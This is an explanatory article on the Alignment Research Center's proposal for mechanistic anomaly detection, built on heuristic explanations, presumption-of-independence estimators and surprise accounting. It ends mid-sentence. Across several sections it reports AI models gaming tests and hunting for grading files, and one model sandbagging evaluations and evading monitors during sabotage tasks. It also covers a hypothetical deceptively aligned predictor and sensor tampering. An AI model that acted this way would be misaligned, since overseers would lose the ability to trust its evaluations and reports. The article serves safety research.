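# Mechanistic anomaly detection and heuristic explanations as substitutes for full model understanding

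## Why good behaviour alone does not show that a model can be trusted

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposed safety method for artificial intelligence that would flag an output if the model produced it by an unusual internal mechanism, whether or not the input looks unusual. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on aligning future machine learning systems with human interests, proposed it in 2022. ARC hopes to base the method on heuristic explanations, which are deductive but unproven accounts of why a network behaves as it does. No person would have to read or understand them. The motive for this work is doubt about the usual way of deciding whether to trust a model, which is to watch what it does.

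### Networks, training and deployment

A neural network takes in text, an image or camera footage as a list of numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers through many layers, and produces a prediction, a sentence or an action. The multipliers, called weights, stay the same from one input to the next, and a large model has many billions of them. The intermediate results, called activations, change with every input. Anyone who has the weights can compute every activation for any input, but it is hard to work out what those numbers mean.

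Developers train a model's weights rather than writing them by hand. They start from random values, run the network on examples, score the results, and use an algorithm called gradient descent to adjust each weight slightly in the direction that improves the score. They repeat this an enormous number of times. The training distribution is the range of examples used and how often each kind appears. Deployment is the use of the trained model for real work, where the inputs may differ from anything in training.

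Training of this kind selects for results, and different internal procedures can earn the same score. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an essay for general readers, describes a robot rewarded for putting strawberries in a metal bucket. The robot may have learned to pick strawberries, but if strawberries were the only red things nearby and the bucket was the brightest object, it may have learned to throw red things at light sources instead. Its scores in the strawberry field would be the same either way. Outside the field, a robot that had learned the second procedure might grab someone's reddish nose and try to throw it at a streetlight.

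### The diamond in the vault

ARC's standard example, from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), is a diamond in a vault full of sensors and actuators that are too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system operates them. A trained predictor takes the camera footage so far and a candidate plan of action, and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate samples of predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches through many plans for one whose predicted footage this model rates highly. A person can follow the simple plans step by step, but can judge the complicated ones only by their footage.

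Footage may appear to show the diamond on its pedestal because the plan stopped the thief, or because the thief swapped in a fake or taped a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The AI system may even have arranged the deception itself. The rating depends only on the footage, so two plans that produce the same footage get the same rating, whether or not the diamond is still there. Making the measurements look good without making the measured situation good is called sensor tampering. Where tampering is easier than stopping thieves, a search for highly rated plans will tend to find ones that tamper.

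Christiano and colleagues think it is worth adding more cameras, including some that watch the others, but they don't want to rely on this because ARC wants training methods that hold in the worst case, and a sophisticated enough system may get round any given set of sensors. They also think it is bad to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from one's own security system. Someone who cares mainly about the next few years could reasonably answer that good sensors are enough for now. The worst-case standard is a choice of research strategy, and the vault story alone does not show that the worst case will arise in real systems.

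Another remedy is to train an extra output, a "reporter", to answer questions using the predictor's internals. If the predictor correctly forecasts what a doctored camera will show, its internal calculation must account for the doctoring somewhere. Getting that information out is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The reporter could be trained on cases so simple that people are sure of the right answers, but two very different reporters would pass that training. One translates what the predictor has computed into human terms. The other predicts what a person would believe after seeing the footage and gives that as its answer. The two agree wherever people are right, so the training score cannot separate them. If the people who label the cases make a mistake, the reporter that imitates people scores higher because it copies the mistake. The two reporters give different answers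 when the tampering is too clever for a person to notice, which is the case the reporter was meant to handle.

A clever operator could make the training cases harder by stealing the diamond in ways that fool the other people watching, and then labelling those cases truthfully. Training on these cases would penalise a reporter that imitates the people who were fooled. A reporter that imitates the operator would still pass, but it would fail on any trick she could not have devised herself.

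Even when the cameras work correctly, a model can behave well in training because that serves another goal, while remaining able to behave differently later. This is called deceptive alignment. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the 2022 Alignment Research Center (ARC) post that set out the proposal, gives the example of a video predictor that selects its outputs for their effect on the number of paperclips in the world. It predicts accurately during training because accurate predictions keep it in service. Once deployed, it concludes that deliberately false predictions would help a robot rebellion and so lead to more paperclips. ARC presented the case as speculative.

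Suppose someone thinks a model is nine times as likely to be honest as to be deceptively aligned, and that either kind of model would certainly pass a given test. Passing then doesn't change the odds, so after ten thousand passes they are still nine to one. If a deceptive model would instead fail each test independently with a probability of one in a thousand, its chance of passing all ten thousand would be 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.000045, and the same run of passes would raise the odds of honesty to roughly 200,000 to one. Good behaviour can therefore be very strong evidence of honesty or no evidence at all, depending on how reliably a deceptive model could tell a test from real use.

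### Whether models can tell a test from real use

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) worries about systems more capable than today's. Its 2026 *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* asked whether a highly intelligent system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Running the system on a huge number of inputs may not answer this, because the system may not fall for "honey pots", which are staged opportunities to misbehave.

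Milder forms of the problem have already appeared. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed awareness of being tested at a rate of 1 to 2 per cent, compared with 20.6 per cent for experimental models. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and some models there looked for the files that would grade them. Removing the awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and injecting it reduced such behaviour, so the awareness was affecting what the models did. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had gone within months from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of their US counterparts.

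A small experiment from November 2026, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), illustrates the effect. In a programming environment with a tempting illegitimate shortcut, peralice added one line to the start of the prompt, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. The previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed (57 per cent against 53). Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary benchmark task that happened to have exploitable flaws. The work took a couple of days, the before-and-after comparison used a single environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Older models can show a related sensitivity. *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* (Fadelli) describes a study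 in which ten of them followed a rule about 5 to 50 percentage points more often when the prompt suggested that someone might be monitoring the answers.

Models can behave worse in tests than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, drew on in December 2026. They compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they heed warnings with how they behaved in roughly matching cases from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The models' written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, against 4.6 to 23.5 per cent in real use. Their success in the test depended on what they guessed it was for. They succeeded in 61.3 per cent of the attempts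 in which they guessed correctly, but in 22.8 per cent of those in which they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions, presumably because a model on the lookout for planted instructions has a reason to ignore a warning.

Hsu and Arnesen caution that the matching was approximate and that the study included only six models. Still, their result is consistent with peralice's. A test score can be too high or too low, and correcting it requires knowing what the model thought the test was. OpenAI also found that each generation of models is better at spotting tests, so an environment that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next.

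### Reading the model's written reasoning

Much of this evidence comes from the chain of thought, the reasoning that current models write out before they answer or act. Developers monitor it for signs of bad intent, and it has been one of their better tools. But training can shape the chain of thought like any other output, and nothing guarantees that it records the calculation that determined the answer.

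OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released on 3 September with its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* quotes a stronger phrase from OpenAI's safety documentation, "a substantial decrease", and notes that OpenAI researchers called this kind of monitoring "fragile" in 2025.

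OpenAI notes that the evasions came largely from tests in which people instructed the model to evade, and it saw no sign of hidden messages inside innocent-looking reasoning. It also judges Astra better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That figure is hard to interpret on its own, because flags fall both when a model misbehaves less and when its misbehaviour becomes harder to see. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways of auditing a model that go beyond its chain of thought.

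Monitoring a model's chain of thought may also become less effective for reasons unrelated to deception. Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before the model produces any text. In Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worry less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies may take the technique further until nobody can read the reasoning at all. Even a legible chain of thought may omit something important. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* (2026), an overview, reports that Anthropic's Mythos model behaved as though it had recognised a test, while its written reasoning showed no sign of this.

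### Between behaviour and full understanding

The evidence discussed so far comes from a model's behaviour, including its written reasoning. At the other extreme, full understanding would mean knowing what each part of the network computes, well enough to predict what the model would do in situations nobody has tried. No one understands a large model this well. Even the much narrower task of accurately estimating a network's average output from its weights is challenging for tiny trained networks, according to the Alignment Research Center.

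A measurement of a model's weights and activations could give partial evidence of whether the model is working in its usual way, even if nobody knows what that way is. It would use information that output tests don't, and it would take much less human effort than fully understanding the model, which matters when the network is far too big to study piece by piece.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes that, in the vault example, the developer collect cases in which the diamond certainly stayed put. An algorithm would then look for an explanation, in terms of the weights and the inputs, of why the predicted footage shows a diamond. Given a new plan with equally reassuring footage, the algorithm would check whether the same explanation still applies. It should not apply if the plan puts a photograph over the lens, because the explanation depends on a real diamond reflecting light into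 the camera. ARC hopes the same method would flag the paperclip predictor. In training, the predictor's answers vary because its beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. In the rebellion, its answers vary because of strategy. The developer could respond to a flag by shutting the system down and retraining it on the flagged case. ARC concedes that this may be inadequate when the stakes are high, since even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, and people may be unable to judge the flagged case.

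ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, and colleagues published their report on latent knowledge in December 2021, hoping that within a year they would either have made real progress or know why the problem was hard. Mechanistic anomaly detection followed in 2022 as one possible solution, though ARC said at the time that it lacked an adequate notion of "explanation". Christiano later worked on AI evaluation for the US government, then returned in 2026 to lead ARC and its search for mechanistic explanations. That September he also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).

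Suppose such a detector ran alongside a model whose plans were too complicated for people to follow. On most days it would flag nothing, and people would want to take that as a reason to check the model's work less often, or to let it act on more of its plans without approval. The question for the proposal is whether partial knowledge of a model's internals could justify that, and what people would still not know about the model.

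## How a heuristic explanation accounts for a model's behaviour

A heuristic explanation, as ARC uses the term, is a calculation that gives partial knowledge of a model. It estimates how often the model does something, such as answer correctly, by following how the model's weights combine with its inputs. The approach borrows from two older ways of studying a network's internals, formal proof and interpretability, but gives up something that each offers.

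### Between proof and interpretation

The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* draws on an experiment by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to pick the largest of several numbers, and then proved that its accuracy was at least a certain value. A proof that checks every input gives the exact accuracy but is very long. At the other extreme, a one-line proof shows only that the network is right at least 0 per cent of the time. Proofs that use some knowledge of how the network works fall in between, with shorter proofs giving weaker guarantees.

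The guarantee weakens because a proof has to allow for the worst case in every possible interaction between parts of the network, including interactions irrelevant to the behaviour. ARC considers such guarantees unworkable for large networks. Its heuristic explanation of the same small transformer approximated the incidental interactions instead of bounding them. The resulting estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven minimums but, unlike those minimums, could be too high.

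Interpretability researchers, who try to work out in human terms what the parts of a network compute, already rely on unproven assumptions. In one network that classifies images, a neuron that responds to curves feeds a later neuron that also responds to curves, and researchers attribute the later neuron's behaviour to this connection. They assume that no other neuron cancels the signal until somebody finds one that does. The field has no agreed test of when an explanation is good enough. For example, if a network has memorised a list of facts, it is unclear whether the list counts as an explanation.

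Interpretability also depends on people recognising what they find. In *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, a Harvard thesis written mostly at ARC, Wu (2025) warns that future systems may reason with concepts that have no human counterpart. A heuristic explanation avoids this problem because one program would find it and another would use it. But Wu expects the explanation to be as big as the model, so people would have to judge it by a mathematical standard instead of by reading it.

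### The presumption of independence

Mathematicians often have good reasons to believe things they can't prove. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts with twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Among the numbers up to a large N, about one in ln N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. It is very hard to calculate how often x and x + 2 are both prime, but if the two events are independent, their probabilities multiply, which gives about N/(ln N)² such pairs up to N.

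A heuristic explanation combines ordinary deduction with one further assumption, the presumption of independence. When nothing is known about how two quantities are related, this presumption treats the average of their product as equal to the product of their averages, or E(XY) = E(X)E(Y).

The presumption of independence can fail completely. It predicts as many prime pairs of the form x and x + 1 as of the form x and x + 2, but 2 and 3 are the only neighbouring primes, because one of any two neighbours is even. For twin primes, the known corrections are smaller. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime, but accounting for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on lowers the estimate again. Together, these corrections raise the estimate by about 30 per cent. Nobody has proved the corrected estimate, so it could still need another correction.

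Such an estimate is therefore uncertain in two ways. The first is chance, which the calculation allows for. The method predicts about one twin prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but there could easily be none or two. The second is that everyone may have overlooked a relationship, which the calculation doesn't allow for. For example, the calculation for x and x + 1 gave a probability of 1 to the false claim that infinitely many prime pairs exist. An estimate that a model fails once in a billion uses would also depend on nobody having missed anything important.

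An example that Wu credits to Mark Xu shows how much an overlooked relationship can matter. A completed Sudoku grid has 81 cells, and every row, column and three-by-three box contains each of the digits 1 to 9 once. One way to estimate the number of such grids is to assume each box is filled correctly and then treat the remaining 18 rules, one for each row and column, as independent. This gives about 15,000 grids, but the true number is about 7 × 10²¹.

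The rules are closely related. Three correct boxes side by side contain each digit exactly three times, so if two of the rows running through them are correct, the third must be too. The same holds for columns, which makes six of the 18 rules redundant. Using this one observation about the structure to drop those six rules raises the estimate by fifteen orders of magnitude, to about 3 × 10¹⁹, which is still too low by a factor of a couple of hundred.

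### What an estimator takes in and returns

A proof checker is a program that takes a mathematical statement and a supposed proof, and reports whether the proof works. Christiano and colleagues want a similar program for making estimates, called a heuristic estimator. It would take a precisely defined quantity, such as the average output of a network with given weights, and a set of arguments that point out structure. It would then return an estimate of the quantity, even if it were given no arguments. Like a proof checker, it would not search for arguments itself, so its estimate could only be as good as the arguments supplied.

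*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this by estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. With no arguments, each digit could equally be anything from 0 to 9, so its average is 4.5 and the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A calculation showing that the digit for 101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and another showing that the digit for 102 is 4 lowers it back to 90. Once all twenty digits are known, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

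The calculation for 101 was correct, but it moved the estimate slightly further from the truth. According to the 2022 paper, this is to be expected of any estimator, however good. Selecting which arguments to supply can distort the estimate more. The digit for 104 is 9, so someone who supplied only the calculations for 101 and 104 would raise the estimate to 95 without saying anything false. For the same reason, an explanation of a network would be worthless if the network's developers had picked it because it gave a reassuring failure rate.

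Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good estimator should have. It should return the right value for a constant, and its estimate of a sum should be the sum of its estimates. If it is given a proof that a quantity is never negative, its estimate should not be negative either. Irrelevant arguments should not change the estimate, and neither should repeating or reordering the relevant ones. When the arguments give no reason to think two quantities are related, the estimator should estimate the average of their product by multiplying their averages.

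Simple estimators can lack these seemingly modest properties. Suppose an estimator returns the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds. Let A and B be two statements so complicated that nobody can prove anything about either. Exactly one of four combinations holds (both true, both false, only A true, or only B true), so their probabilities must add up to 1. The midpoint estimator gives each combination a probability of a half, for a total of 2. The 2022 paper identified no estimator with all six properties.

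### From two neurons to a whole network

Many networks apply a function called ReLU at each neuron, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with 0. If the input z follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1), ReLU(z) is 0 half the time, and its average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399.

The average product of two such neurons' outputs depends on how their inputs are related. If nothing is known about that relationship, the presumption of independence gives an estimate of 0.399 × 0.399, or about 0.159. If we can see from the weights that both neurons receive the same z, the product is ReLU(z)², which equals z² half the time and 0 otherwise, so its average is 0.5. If one neuron instead receives the negative of the other's input, at least one of them always outputs 0, so the average product is 0. Each neuron's outputs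 have the same distribution in all three cases, so the estimate changes only when the argument includes how the inputs are related.

The estimates for the two neurons with opposite inputs can be used to estimate the average output of a neuron in the next layer that adds their outputs, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. Wu gives the formula for this step. If a neuron's input follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, its average output is μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area to the left of it. Here μ is 2 × 0.399 − 1, or about −0.20. The standard deviation depends on how the two outputs are related. If they were unrelated, their sum would have a variance of about 0.68, and the formula would give an average output of 0.238. Because one is 0 whenever the other is positive, the variance is about 0.36, and the formula gives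 0.153.

The true value is 0.167. The remaining error arises because the formula assumes a bell curve, but the sum of these two outputs is the absolute value of z, which clusters near 0 and has a long tail on one side. Reducing the error further requires a description of the numbers that includes this skew.

Cumulants are a series of quantities that describe a distribution in increasing detail. First-order cumulants are averages. Second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, which measure how much quantities vary and how strongly they move together. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a bell curve, so they measure how a distribution departs from that shape. Cumulant propagation, an algorithm from the 2022 paper, starts with the cumulants of the inputs and works out each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer.

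Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, describe the two operations this takes. When a layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up, a standard rule converts the cumulants of the inputs into those of the sums. When the layer applies ReLU, the algorithm approximates the result with the first few terms of a series. It stops at a chosen order because the number of entries grows quickly. A layer of 256 neurons has 256 averages, 65,536 covariances, and nearly 17 million entries at third order. Leaving out the higher orders is a broader use of the presumption of independence, since it treats as absent any relationships that nobody has pointed out.

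On wide networks with random weights, this method can beat sampling. But training creates relationships that make particular high-order cumulants important. The algorithm would need some form of advice about which ones to track, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*.

### What makes an estimate mechanistic

These numbers were estimated without running the small network on any examples. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls such estimates mechanistic, though its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) acknowledges that ARC has no clear definition of the word. ARC's working rule is never to assume that unexamined cases resemble examined ones.

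The same essay applies the rule to the question of what share of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, so it scores −1. An average score of 0 would mean that half the numbers have an even number of prime factors.

Suppose someone checks m of the 2³⁰ numbers and adds up their scores. A sampling estimator multiplies the total by 1/m, on the assumption that the unchecked numbers are like the checked ones. A mechanistic estimator can multiply it by 1/2³⁰ instead. This rests on the presumption that scores of +1 and −1 are equally common and independent of one another, so every unchecked number contributes 0. If 520 of 1,000 checked numbers score +1, the total is 40. The sampling estimate of the average is 0.04, which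 corresponds to 52 per cent of all the numbers having an even number of prime factors. The mechanistic estimate is about 0.00000004, which corresponds to almost exactly 50 per cent.

In this case the mechanistic presumptions look sound. Mathematicians have proved that the scores balance out in the long run, and the lack of any relationship between them would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, an unproven conjecture about the primes. But if every number had scored +1, this would have been obvious to anyone who checked a thousand of them, while the mechanistic estimate would have stayed near 0 until someone supplied a reason. For most purposes it would be foolish to ignore such evidence, and Wu accepts that arguments from observed cases are often more convincing.

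The argument for not generalizing from observed cases rests on deceptive alignment. The hypothetical paperclip predictor behaved well in every case people examined because they were examining it, so those cases were no guide to the rest. ARC applies the same rule inside the network. If the activations of two neurons rise and fall together on 100 sampled inputs, a mechanistic estimator may not generalize that pattern to other inputs. Otherwise, the network's internal activity could mislead its examiners just as its outputs could.

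The rule allows an estimator to choose at random which numbers to check, as long as it draws no conclusion about the others. The rule can't apply to the outside world, because no calculation from a model's weights would reveal how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) would learn such facts from samples, on the grounds that training has shaped the model to look good to people and nothing has shaped the world in that way. This distinction seems reasonable when the inputs come from ordinary users, but less clearly so when they come from people trying to make a model misbehave, and ARC says it has spent very little time on real data.

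### Counting coincidences in bits

Searching for explanations requires a way to score them, and ARC proposes surprise accounting, which measures coincidence in bits. One bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing on a particular side. The score, which should be as low as possible, is the number of bits in the explanation itself, for features that happened to be just right, plus the number of bits needed to account for the behaviour once those features are known.

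The Alignment Research Center works through a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. The inputs go into two halves made of AND, OR and NOT gates, and a final gate combines the halves. The wiring looks haphazard, yet the output is TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. The totals fall as the explanation takes in more of the structure:

| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
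|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates of the two halves also match up in a regular pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Wherever one half has an AND, the other also has an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin toss, or one bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so noticing that the final gate is an OR reduces the surprise of each TRUE to 0.415 bits. The pattern of NOT gates makes the circuit's two halves disagree slightly more often than chance. Noticing this reduces the surprise a little more, but the pattern takes 15 bits to describe. The last observation is that one half computes the opposite of the other, so the OR of the two is always TRUE and no surprise remains.

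This also suggests that we fully understand a behaviour when the total matches the amount of selection that went into producing it, since there is then no reason to expect a better explanation. The circuit's designer chose one half at random, built the other as its opposite, and joined them with an OR gate. Those decisions fixed 23 yes-or-no features, the same 23 that the explanation uses. In a neural network, the selection comes from training. A list of memorised facts would be an acceptable explanation if no other explanation had a lower total, and parts of the network could still appear random.

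So far this is more a way of thinking than a usable measure. The final gate added one bit because the only alternatives were AND and OR. If the designer could have used any of the sixteen possible two-input gates, the same observation would have added four bits. For a real network, somebody would have to decide what the alternatives were. The example also suggests that automatic search could be difficult. Noticing the NOT gates saved less than a tenth of a bit at the time, so a search that kept only clear improvements could have discarded that step, even though the complete explanation depends on it.

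### Errors that an estimator should not be able to predict

Even with a good score, it would still be unclear how to turn an explanation into a number without bias. In 2024, Christiano and colleagues approached this problem using the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, someone who expects the next piece of evidence to raise their estimate should raise it now.

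G(Y | Π) denotes the estimate of a quantity Y given a set of arguments Π, and Π′ is a smaller set taken from Π. One version of the principle, called iterated estimation, is G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′). Given only Π′, the expected change in the estimate from adding the remaining arguments should be zero. In the square root example, after the digit for 101 has moved the estimate to 90.5, the digit for 102 will move it to one of ten equally likely values from 86 to 95, which average 90.5. A related condition, error orthogonality, requires that an estimator's error be uncorrelated with its other estimates based on the same arguments or fewer. If it were correlated with one of them, mixing in some of that other estimate would give a better answer.

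Both conditions refer to the estimator's guesses about its own output. A program could therefore satisfy iterated estimation by recognising questions about itself and returning the required answer as a special case, without becoming any more sensible. The conditions also put little constraint on estimates of simple quantities, where they would be most useful to someone designing an estimator.

The paper therefore tries a more objective condition called accuracy, which requires an estimator's errors to average out to zero across a chosen range of problems and to be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors. It tests this condition on two problems. The first is estimating the average product of several related normal variables. The paper proves that computing a natural kind of accurate estimator, a linear one, is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to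 a large logic puzzle, for which no fast method is known. It finds fast methods for approximate accuracy, but only under extra assumptions. The second problem is estimating the permanent, a quantity calculated from a table of numbers much like a determinant but without the minus signs. The paper builds an accurate estimator from three simple predictors, but runs into obstacles here too. It rejects accuracy as the formal meaning of unpredictable errors and leaves the right meaning open.

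Particular methods such as cumulant propagation don't need a general definition, because researchers can test them on networks small enough to check by brute force. The lack of a definition matters more for large models and very rare failures, where researchers can't do this and people would have to trust the method itself. In 2025, ARC moved away from the search for ideal properties and, according to *ARC progress update*, reorganised its research around the more concrete goal of beating random sampling.

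### Why there should be an explanation to find

A mechanistic estimator does not take a pattern in a model's behaviour into account until somebody points out its cause, so it is useless for behaviour that has no cause. ARC hopes that no such behaviour exists, based on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle, according to which an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason behind it. For example, if the digit 3 made up 11 per cent of the digits of π instead of 10, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

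Chebyshev's bias is a real case. Odd primes leave a remainder of either 1 or 3 when divided by 4, and as the primes are counted, those with remainder 3 are nearly always ahead. Wu estimates that if the remainders were random, the chance of so lopsided a count among the first 10,000 primes would be about 1 per cent. Mathematicians have an informal reason for the bias, but the only proofs assume strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

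The principle doesn't apply to every coincidence. The first 100,000 digits of π contain more odd digits than even ones, but this needs no explanation because it had roughly an even chance of happening. Hilton, who works at ARC, proposes judging how unlikely a coincidence is against the complexity of the statement that describes it. Ten bits can specify about a thousand statements, so if each had a 1 per cent chance of being true, about ten would be true by luck. A coincidence that takes ten bits to describe therefore needs an explanation only if its probability was much lower than one in a thousand. The performance of trained networks should meet this test, because they do their tasks far better than random networks, and better than anyone could expect from trying as many random functions as there are networks of that size.

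The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) uses reversible circuits, in which each possible output comes from exactly one input, to make the idea precise. Its example is a circuit that maps 3n-bit strings to 3n-bit strings and never turns an input ending in n zeros into an output ending in n zeros. If n is 10, about a million inputs have that ending, and each has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output with the same ending. A circuit that scrambled its inputs at random would produce about a thousand matches, and the chance of it producing none is roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

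Some circuits have this property for a simple reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones. ARC conjectures that there is always a reason, in the sense that there is a fast program that checks a circuit together with a short piece of advice about it. For every circuit with the property, some advice must make the program accept, but for 99 per cent of random circuits, no advice may do so. Without the 1 per cent allowance, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists believe is false because it would mean that every true statement of a certain very broad class has a short proof.

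The evidence for the conjecture comes mostly from mathematical experience. Christiano and colleagues examined a random sample from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument based on the presumption of independence for more than 75 per cent of the list. They warned against taking the figure too seriously, since they had no formal standard to guard against their own bias. Number theory may also be a favourable case, because primes have a compact definition, whereas training adjusts billions of weights to fit a large amount of data.

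The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reports that some researchers share its intuition and others don't. It thinks the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. A disproof might be possible, and could lead ARC to give up explaining networks this way. Others have since developed the idea. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, with one plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. Dunbar (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, proposes a version about neural networks, which would be closer to ARC's purpose.

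Even if the conjecture is true, it only guarantees that good advice exists. Finding that advice could be hopeless, because cryptographers believe a circuit can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond what the circuit does. Wu suggests avoiding this problem by building the explanation while the network is trained. Developers could start with an empty explanation for the random initial weights and update it after every small adjustment to them, recording each piece of structure as it forms. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) intends to work this way, but acknowledged in 2026 that it did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate.

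## How the anomaly test would work

An explanation of why the vault predictor's footage so often shows a diamond would account for an average over many plans, but the anomaly test has to judge each new plan individually. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) sketched a procedure for applying such an explanation to a single plan.

### Normal variation and a new input

The procedure starts with a function f, which runs the model on an input and measures some property of the output as a number. In the vault example, f(x) could be 1 if the predicted footage for plan x shows the diamond and 0 if it doesn't. The developer also has a trusted set D of examples on which people believe the model behaves well for acceptable reasons. Across D, f varies around its average, E[f]. Given a new input x*, the test tries to determine how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that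 normally make f vary.

For example, let f = A + B, where A and B are unrelated quantities computed inside the model. Both average 0 on the trusted set, but A has a variance of 0.999 and B has a variance of 0.001. An explanation that treated B as always 0 would still account for 99.9 per cent of the variance in f. Now suppose that f(x*) = 3. If A is 3 and B is 0, A, the usual source of variation, accounts for all of the output's difference from its average. If A is 2 and B is 1, A accounts for two thirds of the difference, and if A is 0 and B is 3, it accounts for none. The output is 3 in all three cases, so the output alone can't distinguish them. The example also shows how an explanation of an average can apply to a single input, since each term has both an average over the trusted set and a value on x*.

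Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual objects. Mark Xu, who developed the proposal with Christiano, gave the example of a widget manufacturer in a 2023 interview with Filan, a podcast host. The manufacturer may not know what a bad widget looks like, but it can measure every widget and reject any that is more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. Applied to a model's inputs, this test would flag unusual inputs that the model handles in its usual way and miss ordinary inputs that it handles in an unusual way. For example, a model that has learned to add can use the same method on two numbers larger than any it saw in training, and Xu would not want that input flagged.

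The developer could measure the model's activations instead. In *Heuristic Arguments*, a short talk about ARC's work, Neyman (2023) gives two reasons this may not be enough. A simple detector treats every direction in the activations as equally important, although some affect the model's behaviour much more than others. The anomaly may also lie in a combination of activations, such as the product of three of them.

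Suppose three activations are always 1 or −1, and their product is 1 throughout the trusted set. Then either all three are 1 or exactly one is. If the four possible combinations are equally common, each activation averages 0 and no two are correlated. On a new input, all three are −1. Each value and each pair of values also appears in the trusted set, but the product is −1. A detector based on averages and correlations would give this input the same score as any other. An explanation showing that the model's good behaviour depends on the product would give the developer a reason to check it.

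Neyman's version of the test finds the features that explain why a model earns a high reward on the trusted set, then uses only those features to predict its reward on x*. If the model earns a high reward on x* that the features don't predict, it must have earned it in some other way. His example is a robot arm that OpenAI tried to train to grasp a ball. It learned to position itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. If the features that explained real grasps concerned contact between the hand and the ball, they would not predict a high reward for this trick.

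### Allowing for bad reasons in the trusted set

Neyman's version works if the explanation contains only good reasons, but the best explanation may contain bad ones too. The Alignment Research Center points out that even if a trusted set contains no tampering, tampering may still have a small probability in the distribution the set came from. A thorough explanation of the predictor would then include how it predicts what a tampered camera will show. That explanation would also account for tampered footage, so the test would not flag the footage as anomalous.

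ARC's remedy is to see what happens when the less important parts of the explanation are missing. The full procedure is:

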